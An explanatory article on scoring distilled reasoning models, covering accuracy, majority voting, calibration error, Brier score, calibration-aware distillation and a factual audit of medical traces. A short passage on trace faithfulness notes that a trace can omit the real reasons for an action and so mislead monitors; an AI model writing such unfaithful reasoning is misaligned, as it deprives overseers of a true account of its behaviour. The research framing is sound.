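# Evaluating distilled reasoning models beyond answer accuracy, self-consistency and calibration error

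## Distilled reasoning models and the scores given to their answers

A distilled reasoning model is a language model, usually a small one, trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger, stronger model. The larger model is called the teacher, and the smaller one, which costs much less to run, is called the student. Language models generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a reasoning model generates many tokens before it gives its answer. In this text, called the trace or chain of thought, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks calculations and sometimes starts over.

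Developers mostly judge the student by how often its answers are right, how often the majority answer from several attempts is right, and how well its confidence matches its record. These measures are sensible but may not be enough. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a case in medicine where distillation improved the answer scores but increased the factual errors in the written steps.

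### What a trace looks like

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, their report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, print a few traces in full. One of them deals with a competition question. Let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2},$$

where the $a_k$ are positive numbers that add up to 17. For exactly one positive integer $n$, $S_n$ is also an integer. Which $n$ is it?

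The model opens in a chatty tone, treats each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, and uses calculus to reach $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$. It then rechecks its work because the result looks too simple. For $S_n$ to be an integer $m$, $(m-n^2)(m+n^2)$ must equal 289. Since 289 is $17^2$, the possible factor pairs are 1 × 289 and 17 × 17. The pair 17 × 17 would make $n$ zero, which the question rules out, and 1 × 289 gives $n=12$. A short, tidy solution follows the trace and ends with a boxed 12, the only part a grader needs.

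### How a student learns from a teacher

The plainest recipe is fine-tuning on traces. The teacher writes solutions to a large set of questions in advance, and training then adjusts the student so that it gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote, given everything before it. As a loss to minimise, for a question $x$ and a teacher's text $y$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

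Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the student's probabilities. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts fine-tuning on traces with classical distillation, where the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Fine-tuning on traces needs only the text, so anyone who can collect a teacher's output can do it.

The loss treats all of the teacher's tokens alike, so the student is trained to imitate a false statement halfway through a trace as much as the correct answer at the end. Developers therefore choose which traces to train on, often by answer filtering, in which they sample several traces for each question and keep those whose final answer is correct. A program can do this whenever the answer is a number or an option letter. Answer filtering can't remove a trace that goes wrong and recovers, or one whose error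 doesn't affect the result.

DeepSeek's R1-Distill models are a well-documented example. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts questions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. R1 was rewarded largely for correct final answers. Guo and colleagues write that for the distilled models they "apply only SFT and do not include an RL stage", where SFT (supervised fine-tuning) means training on fixed example texts. They add that RL could raise the distilled models' scores substantially, but leave that work to others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes the family as a transfer of R1's outputs into smaller models of a standard design.

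About 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 example texts are reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, and the rest cover things like writing and factual questions. For each reasoning prompt, the team sampled several responses from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, because these were hard to read. Where no simple rule could check an answer, another DeepSeek model compared the response with a reference. One judging prompt in the report gives the criterion as agreement "in both reasoning process and final conclusion". Part of the data may therefore have passed a check whose instructions at least mentioned the reasoning, though such a check gives one verdict on the whole response rather than on each step.

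Six openly available models were then trained on this data for two or three passes. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This literature calls each model before this training a base model, and this base student is the natural comparison for the distilled student.

Distillation worked well, judging by the answers. On AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, the distilled 32-billion-parameter student got 72.6% of questions right, while a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base model by large-scale RL alone got 47.0%. Other groups soon copied the method. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys their datasets, which typically pair maths or coding problems with R1 traces that passed some validation.

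Fine-tuning on traces has a known weakness. In training, the student continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own, so one early slip can lead it into text unlike anything it was trained on. Song and Zheng connect this to older work on imitation learning, which shows that if a learner makes errors at a small rate $\epsilon$ along the expert's path, its total error over $T$ steps can in the worst case grow as $\epsilon T^2$. DeepSeek's training examples average more than 5,000 tokens, so errors can compound over many steps.

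On-policy distillation changes who does the writing. The student answers the question itself, and the teacher scores each token that the student chose. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, gives the signal for a token $x_t$ as

$$d_t=\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t)-\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t).$$

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.1. Then $d_t=\log 6\approx 1.79$, and training makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities were swapped, $d_t$ would be negative and training would make the token more likely. The average of $d_t$ over the student's own samples estimates the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when the student puts probability where the teacher puts little. *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out that, as a side effect, students trained with this objective tend to settle on one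 of the teacher's ways of continuing and become more deterministic. This would presumably also make repeated samples agree more often, whether or not they are right.

The teacher's scores also deserve some caution. Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead once the student has made a mistake, because the teacher is then continuing from text it would not have written. The method discourages a false statement more strongly when the teacher assigns it a lower probability in context, and doesn't require anyone to check whether the statement is false.

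*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) defines another variant, on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student but is given a different context for each role. The teacher's context includes information the student won't have when it is used, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions.

### Four scores for answers

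A test has $N$ questions, and the correct answer to question $i$ is $y_i$. The function $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it isn't.

Greedy accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when it always takes its most probable next token. If $g_i$ is the answer it reaches that way,

$$\text{Greedy accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_i=y_i].$$

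Greedy decoding takes one run per question and involves no deliberate randomness, so it is useful for quick comparisons. It is less suited to long reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues found that it made their models repeat themselves more and made scores vary a lot between training checkpoints. They instead sampled several responses per question, with some randomness, and reported the average share that were correct, which they called pass@1.

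Self-consistency accuracy, or SC@k, asks about the majority of $k$ sampled traces. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method. If the samples for question $i$ end in the answers $a_{i1},\dots,a_{ik}$, the model's collective answer is the most frequent one:

$$m_i=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=a],\qquad \text{SC@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[m_i=y_i].$$

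Self-consistency rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. It produced large gains for the models of the time. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. SC@k is the right score for a system that has enough compute to sample several answers and vote, and it varies less by chance than a score based on a single sample. A program must be able to match the answers against each other, so SC@k suits numbers and option letters much better than essays.

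The R1-Distill student models show how much majority-vote accuracy can differ from single-sample accuracy. The figures are percentages on AIME 2024 from Guo and colleagues, who call the majority-vote score cons@64.

| Distilled student | Base student | Average single sample (pass@1) | Majority of 64 samples |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 |
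| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 86.7 |

On AIME 2024, the 7B and 32B students score the same under majority voting, although a single trace from the 32B student is much more likely to reach the correct answer. The 14B student beats the 7B student by 14 points on single samples but loses to it under majority voting. That loss is only one question out of thirty, too small a difference to mean much. A model can get a question right by majority vote even when a large minority of its traces reach other answers.

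The remaining two scores concern confidence. A convenient measure of confidence is the vote share, the fraction of samples behind the winning answer:

$$c_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=m_i].$$

A model can also state the probability that its answer is right, and the formulas below work with any number between 0 and 1. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the questions into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

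$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of questions in bin $b$. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits the score to Naeini and colleagues. Its appeal is that people can read it directly. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten points on average, so it helps someone who wants to know whether "80% sure" means roughly 80%.

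The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. The score improves when confidence matches accuracy on average and when confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Because it combines the two, it is a good overall measure of a set of confidences but a poor way to find out what is wrong with them.

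### The scores on four questions

Suppose a model answers four questions eight times each.

| Question | Winning votes | Vote share | Majority answer | Squared difference |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | right | 0 |
| B | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | right | 0.0625 |
| C | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | wrong | 0.5625 |
| D | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | right | 0.25 |

Three of the four majority answers are right, so SC@8 is 75%. Of the 32 single samples, 18 are certainly right and the two dissenting votes on question C might be, so the average single-sample accuracy is between 56% and 63%. Measuring greedy accuracy would require a separate run. The squared differences add up to 0.875, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.219. Most of that comes from question C, where the majority answer was wrong but had high confidence.

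For ECE somebody has to choose the bins. Give each confidence level its own bin, to begin with. At 1.00 the model is right every time, so the gap is zero. At 0.75 it is right on one question of two, a gap of 0.25 on half the test. At 0.50 it is right on its only question, a gap of 0.50 on a quarter of the test. The result is

$$\tfrac14(0)+\tfrac12(0.25)+\tfrac14(0.50)=0.25.$$

If all four questions go into a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0. The model is overconfident on B and C taken together and underconfident on D, and these errors cancel exactly.

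Splitting the scale into two equal bins can also produce this result. ECE is 0.25 if the border value 0.50 belongs to the lower bin, but 0 if it belongs to the upper bin, because all four questions then fall in the same bin.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives a general rule for a squared version of the score: the true binned error never exceeds the true unbinned error. Coarse bins can therefore make a model look better calibrated than it is, but never worse. Finer bins have some merit for vote shares. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that confidences with only a few possible values need no further binning, and a winning share out of eight votes has at most eight values.

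But bins can also be too fine, as question D shows. Even if the model's 50% answers are right half the time, a bin with one such question will always show a gap of 0.50, because a single answer is either right or wrong. When bins hold few questions, this noise inflates ECE and makes the model look more miscalibrated than it is. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* shows that this bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of questions. It cites a proposal that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of questions, so that eight times as many questions would justify twice as many bins.

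In real tests, confidences are also very unevenly spread. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that modern models tend to be highly confident, so a few bins near the top carry nearly all the weight. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found a similar pattern when models write their confidence as a number. The numbers cluster on a handful of round values and leave most of the scale empty. Dai and Wang use ten equal bins by default and repeat the calculation with other choices, which seems a reasonable minimum. An ECE is hard to interpret without the bins and the number of questions used to compute it, and a small change in ECE is even harder.

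The Brier score avoids these problems, and it also detects a weakness in the vote shares that the single-bin ECE misses. The vote shares have a Brier score of 0.219, while a model that got the same three questions right and claimed 0.75 confidence every time would have a better score of 0.1875. In this small example, the vote shares are therefore a worse guide to which answers to trust than giving every answer the same confidence.

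### What the scores leave out

None of the formulas above has a term for the trace. Wang and colleagues make this explicit for voting, where their method treats the reasoning as a route to the answer and sums over all routes. For arithmetic, their program takes the first number after the words "The answer is" and does not use the text before them.

It follows that changing the text of the traces in any way does not affect greedy accuracy, SC@k, ECE or the Brier score if the answers and confidences stay fixed. This holds only for recorded outputs. During generation, a different trace might well have led the model to a different answer or confidence.

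The competition question gives a more realistic case than the shopping list. Suppose the model had falsely written that 289 is prime, so that 1 × 289 is its only factorization. The pair it misses, 17 × 17, yields no other answer, so the model still arrives at $n=12$ and every score stays the same. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Filtered Reasoning Score* that calibration concerns whether confidence tracks correct answers, which a model can reach through flawed reasoning.

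There is some evidence, though fairly weak, against relying on answer scores as a proxy for the quality of traces. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, ran seven models on four benchmarks and used a classifier to look for contradictions between neighbouring sentences in each trace. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, this coherence measure had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy or with how often repeated answers agreed. However, with 28 data points a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The classifier is also a crude measure, since a trace can be wrong from start to finish without contradicting itself.

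### Five properties of a trace

"Good reasoning" covers several properties, and a trace can have some of them without the others.

Its statements can be true. "289 is prime" is false whatever role it plays in the argument.

A step in a trace is valid if it follows from what came before, whether or not what came before is true. If 289 were prime, 1 × 289 would be its only factor pair, so the faulty trace makes a valid step from a false premise. A step can also be invalid even though its premise and conclusion are both true, as in "12 works, therefore 12 is the only number that works."

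A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. If a model had met a competition question in training and remembered that the answer was 12, it could write a flawless derivation that had nothing to do with how it got there. Usage of the term varies. Pathak and colleagues score traces for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, but by faithfulness they mean internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, which a judge assesses from the text. Determining whether the text matches the process inside the model is a different and harder problem.

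The answer can depend on the evidence supplied. If we change the 17 in the question to a 3, the same derivation gives $n=2$. A model that still answers 12 was not using the number in the question, however convincing its trace. We can test this by changing the input and checking the answer, without a theory of how the model works internally.

Finally, a trace can be useful to a reader, who can follow it, check it and learn from it. Guo and colleagues found that readability can conflict with accuracy. R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned by RL alone, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace. In a side experiment, they applied RL to the 7B distilled student with an added reward for keeping to one language. Maths scores held steady, but coding scores fell slightly. They still used the reward to train R1 because people prefer text they can read.

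### Who uses traces

Sometimes nobody reads the reasoning. If a program passes on a model's numerical answer and deletes the rest, only the answer is used, and Jiang and colleagues agree that answer scores are then the right ones. The same applies when something else checks the result, such as a test suite that runs the model's code. Spending money on grading the reasoning would be hard to justify in such cases.

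A reader who consults the trace to decide whether to believe the answer mainly needs its statements to be true. Jiang and colleagues have medicine in mind, where a clinician may act on the symptoms, mechanisms and excluded diagnoses given in the trace. Faithfulness matters less to this reader, because a false claim about a drug can do harm even if it played no part in the model's choice of answer.

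The order is nearly reversed for monitors, the people or programs that scan traces for signs of unsafe behaviour. Their job is to find out what the model is really doing, so a trace full of accurate statements doesn't help them if it omits the actual reasons for an action.

Errors in a trace can also affect later training, because one model's traces often become the next model's training data. The fine-tuning loss trains the student to reproduce every token in the traces that pass the filter. A trace that wrongly states that 289 is prime but gives the correct answer, $n = 12$, passes answer filtering, and the next student trains on both claims.

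## How distillation changes calibration

When a teacher's text ends with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.95", the student learns to predict those tokens like any others, so it learns to write high numbers too. Its accuracy usually changes as well, so calibration can move in either direction.

### Confidence after on-policy distillation

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that on-policy distillation makes models severely overconfident. They studied two on-policy self-distillation methods that add help to the teacher's prompt. SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) adds a correct demonstration from the dataset, while SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) adds one of the model's own attempts that passed an automatic check.

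The experiments trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, in which the model reads descriptions of software tools and must choose the correct call. Each response contained reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence between 0 and 1. Qwen3-8B ran with its long-reasoning mode off, so the results may not fully carry over to models that write traces of thousands of tokens.

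| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Tool-use accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 0.897 | 0.587 | 64.7% | 0.971 | 0.324 |
| After SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.486 | 67.6% | 0.996 | 0.321 |
| After SDPO | 80.6% | 0.935 | 0.157 | 66.2% | 0.973 | 0.298 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, distilled students are less overconfident than the models they started from, although Zhang and colleagues write that distillation worsens overconfidence. Mean confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and method, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between the two narrowed and ECE fell in all eight. The students are still badly overconfident.

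When a model's stated confidence is almost 1 on every question, its ECE roughly equals its error rate. The SDFT student got 32.4% of the tool-use questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.321. Any training that makes such a model more accurate will lower its ECE, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. On tool use, SDFT reduced this student's score from 0.396 to 0.085. The measure counts ties as failures, so the score is low mostly because the student gave nearly every answer the same confidence. Olmo's score on the same task rose, though, from 0.351 to 0.503.

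The claim that distillation worsens calibration is better supported outside the training task. When SDFT students were trained on one task and tested on the other, their ECE was higher than the original model's in all four cases. Three of the increases were tiny, but Olmo's ECE on chemistry rose from 0.492 to 0.574.

Overconfidence is also common in models that might serve as teachers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

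### How a teacher passes on unearned confidence

Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation with the loss, which covers the stated confidence as well as the reasoning and the answer. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly from the question alone. A calibrated student's stated confidence would equal $\mu(x)$. The teacher's prompt also contains helpful material $z$, so its chance of success is a different quantity, $\mu_T(x,z)$.

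If $z$ affects the chance of a right answer, no rule that uses only $x$ can reproduce $\mu_T(x,z)$. Under squared error, the student's best prediction is the average of $\mu_T(x,z)$ over the material $z$ that might have come with the question. Zhang and colleagues prove that this average equals $\mu(x)$, so a student that learned the average would be calibrated.

But developers don't choose $z$ at random. They choose correct demonstrations and successful attempts, and over this selected material the teacher's average success rate is higher than the student's:

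$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)\right]>0.$$

Suppose the student gets a question right half the time, while the teacher, with a worked solution in its prompt, always gets it right. The teacher then assigns a high probability to a stated confidence of "1.0" and a low one to "0.5", and training pushes the student towards 1.0. In use, the student has no worked solution and still gets many such questions wrong.

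The extra material also narrows the range of traces the teacher is likely to write. Entropy, $H$, measures how spread out a distribution is. For a trace $A$, a question $X$ and extra material $Z$,

$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X),$$

where $I$ is the information that $Z$ adds about the trace. Training pulls the student towards this narrower range, although nothing in its prompt justifies the added certainty.

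This is a good argument that the confidence target is too high. But training also raises $\mu(x)$, so a student won't necessarily end up more overconfident than it began. On chemistry, the original models already stated average confidences of 0.83 and 0.90 while getting about a third of the questions right, so they had little room to become more confident.

Another, simpler cause may be that the SDFT teacher copies its confidence from the prompt. The teacher prompt that Zhang and colleagues print includes a demonstration ending in "Confidence: 1.0". In principle, a teacher with the correct solution could instead give low confidence to a student's wrong answer.

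### Replacing the confidence target

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), uses the student's success rate as the confidence target. For each training question, the student makes eight attempts and a program checks the answers. If six are right, 0.75 replaces both the confidence that the student wrote and the confidence in the teacher's prompt. Distillation then continues as before. The student states its confidence after its reasoning, so changing the number in the student's text can't affect the scores of the reasoning tokens.

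One attempt per question would allow only the targets 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues found that four or fewer attempts left the model overconfident. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so CaOPD only has to check them. With SDFT, the student has to make the eight attempts specifically for CaOPD. After training, the model states its confidence in a single pass.

| Model and task | Method | Accuracy | With CaOPD | ECE | With CaOPD |
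|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDFT | 49.1% | 50.0% | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDPO | 80.6% | 80.3% | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% | 70.6% | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDPO | 66.2% | 70.9% | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDFT | 45.2% | 44.8% | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDPO | 63.0% | 64.0% | 0.286 | 0.241 |
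| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6% | 72.1% | 0.304 | 0.177 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDPO | 68.0% | 67.6% | 0.314 | 0.180 |

CaOPD lowered ECE in every setting and never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The apparent accuracy gains on tool use are weaker evidence, because the SDFT percentages there are all consistent with a test of only 68 questions, on which a three-point gain would mean two more correct answers.

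Two reinforcement learning (RL) methods that penalise miscalibration lost more accuracy. On chemistry, Qwen3-8B reached 65.8% accuracy with one and 61.6% with the other, compared with 74.5% with ordinary RL. The two methods had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.143 and 0.151. CaOPD on top of SDPO had about the same ECE and 80.3% accuracy.

When used with SDFT on chemistry, CaOPD made Qwen3-8B underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.38 at 50% accuracy. Its effect also transferred unevenly between tasks. After CaOPD training on chemistry, the same model's stated confidence still averaged 0.954 on the tool-use test, where its accuracy was 64.7%.

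*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar idea before RL begins. Its method, CalibSFT, takes confidence targets from a model's own attempts and improved calibration in tests on 16 benchmarks.

### Fine-tuning on traces

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison for ordinary fine-tuning on traces. It compares instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the R1-Distill students of the same size, and with two models that other groups made by applying RL to those students. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. The table gives the ECEs.

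| Test | 14B instruct | 14B distilled | 14B distilled, then RL | 32B instruct | 32B distilled | 32B distilled, then RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.469 | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA (many fields) | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.378 | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.540 | 0.265 | 0.222 | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
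| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

The distilled models were much better calibrated on the four reasoning tests and worse on both factual ones. Much of the improvement on AIME seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. The 32B instruct model got 9.7% of the questions right and the distilled model 65.7%. If both were overconfident at every confidence level, their ECEs imply that mean confidence also rose, from about 0.85 to 0.90.

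Accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because on AIME the distilled model's stated confidences were also a better guide to which answers were right. Zeng and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidences would score 0.5. AUROC rose from 0.695 for the 32B instruct model to 0.813 for the distilled one.

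Long reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Accuracy on SimpleQA stayed between 5% and 8% for all the Qwen-based models, but the distilled ones rarely declined to answer. Across the two factual tests, the 14B instruct model left 1,136 questions unattempted, while its distilled counterpart left 102. For the 32B pair, the number fell from 2,492 to 76.

ECE here covers only attempted questions, so the distilled models' scores include many questions that the instruct models skipped. The distilled 14B model got 2.4% of these extra questions right, and the distilled 32B model got 3.7%. The extra questions don't account for the whole difference in ECE, because the distilled model's ECE was still higher on questions that both models in a pair attempted, at 0.692 against 0.598 for 14B and 0.640 against 0.591 for 32B.

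DeepSeek built these students on Qwen's pretrained models, not the instruct versions, so comparing them with the instruct versions doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Some of the missing "I don't know" answers may instead reflect the students' lack of Qwen's instruction tuning.

### Several confidences from one model

Studies can also disagree because they measure different things and call them all confidence. Even changing the prompt can greatly affect measured calibration. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second round, after the model had answered, the 32B instruct model's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289, while the distilled model's fell from 0.240 to 0.193. The distilled model's advantage therefore shrank from 0.51 to 0.10.

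A study can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its answer tokens instead of the number it states. It can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally at each token) to predict whether the answer will be right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on Qwen3-14B in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, using the hidden state just before the answer.

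| Source of confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | Average ECE on three other factual tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer-token probability | 0.251 | 0.695 |
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.015 | 0.056 |

An evaluator could thus call the same model badly or very well calibrated on the same questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the probe was trained on labelled answers and the other two sources were not. Xi and colleagues also used TriviaQA labels to rescale the stated confidences. This reduced ECE to 0.013 on TriviaQA but only to 0.274 on the other tests, so access to labels doesn't fully explain the probe's advantage on those tests.

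Distillation can change how confident a model sounds and how confident its token probabilities are in opposite directions. In one comparison in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), distillation made a model sound more confident but lowered its token-level confidence, so measuring only its wording would have shown the opposite effect from measuring only its token probabilities.

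Vote share adds information that stated confidence doesn't capture. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) took a plain average of the two. They judged the result by AUROC because stated confidences are often on the wrong scale and a vote share from a few samples is coarse (with two samples, it can only be 0.5 or 1).

One study tested three models, including an 8B student distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With two samples, the student's average AUROC over three maths tests was 79.6% for stated confidence, 74.2% for vote share and 87.2% for the two combined. With eight samples, stated confidence alone reached only 85.9%. Across the models, the two signals were weakly correlated at small sample sizes and more strongly correlated at larger ones, which fits the large early gain from combining them. For someone using a distilled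 model, a second sample and a simple average of the two signals seem worth the extra compute. However, the study didn't test the student model before distillation, so its results don't show whether distillation changed either signal.

The source of the confidences in the training traces also affects the trained model's calibration. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen's pretrained 14B model on traces from the reasoning version. When the traces kept their original confidences, the fine-tuned model's average ECE on the three other tests was 0.522, almost as bad as the reasoning model's 0.542. Replacing those confidences with the share of correct attempts lowered ECE to 0.227, and replacing them with probe scores lowered it to 0.113.

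CaOPD uses the first of these replacements, the share of correct attempts. When Xi and colleagues trained on that share, ECE on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 0.109, slightly worse than the reasoning model's original 0.085. Training on probe scores gave 0.023. They suggest that a student can more easily learn a score that its hidden states already encode. Their training was not on-policy, so this isn't a direct test of CaOPD, but it suggests that the share of correct attempts may not be the best target.

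None of these sources solves the problem of consistent mistakes. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option no matter how Xi and colleagues ordered the choices, every source still gave that option a confidence between 0.65 and 0.89.

### Distilled agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. Developers often distil these abilities into smaller models, but there is very little evidence about how this affects calibration. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) reviewed a core set of 120 papers and found none that tested, on a distilled agent's own runs, whether its confidence matches its chance of completing the whole task.

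A confidence estimator fitted to the teacher's runs may be poorly calibrated on the student's, for two reasons. First, compounding errors make the student's runs unlike the teacher's. Second, the estimator will be too optimistic where the teacher could recover from an error but the student can't. On-policy distillation might help, but this also seems to be untested.

Calibration on single steps can't show whether a model's confidence in completing a long task is calibrated. Suppose an agent must get ten steps right, gets each right 90% of the time and states 0.9 confidence at every step. Its step confidences are perfectly calibrated. If errors are independent, it completes the task about 35% of the time, but if the steps all succeed or fail together, it completes the task 90% of the time. The tool-use experiment of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, but they prompted for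 confidence in an action, not in completing a long task.

### Calibrated answers and uncalibrated reasoning

Perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level $c$,

$$\Pr(\text{answer correct}\mid \text{confidence}=c)=c.$$

This condition, like the scores, does not depend on the trace. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly on six of eight attempts, one through sound derivations and the other through false claims that happen to lead to the right option. CaOPD would give both a target of 0.75, and both could become perfectly calibrated.

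An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the same separation when the answer is wrong. A user asks for the text of Proverbs 18:24, and the correct tool call contains only the book, chapter and verse. The SDFT model and the CaOPD model both add a Bible version and a language, which the user didn't mention. Both models write the same sentence of reasoning before the call, but the SDFT model's stated confidence is 1.00 and the CaOPD model's is 0.10. The lower number could stop a system from running the faulty call, but it doesn't show what is wrong with it.

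## A step-by-step factual audit of a distilled medical model

Jiang and colleagues checked the reasoning traces of a student model that answers medical exam questions for factual errors. After distillation, every answer score they reported was better, but the share of steps with a factual error had risen from about 30% to 50%.

In one example, both versions of the student choose the correct option, D, and both discuss option C in their reasoning. The base student's step about C is correct, but the distilled student mistakes an impaired ability to dilute urine for an impaired ability to concentrate it.

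### How the audit worked

The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from MedQA-USMLE, a multiple-choice set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, with 10,178 questions for training and 1,273 for testing. Both models ran with extended thinking turned off, so their traces are explanations of roughly six to nine steps rather than the thousands of tokens DeepSeek-R1 writes.

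The teacher supplied two traces for each training question. It first answered without seeing the answer key, and the team kept the traces that ended in the correct option. If the teacher couldn't produce enough correct traces for a question, the team showed it the correct option and asked it to reason toward that. These answer-hinted traces made up 870 of the 20,356 traces, or 4.3%. The student then trained on the whole set for three passes with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small number of added weights and keeping the original ones unchanged.

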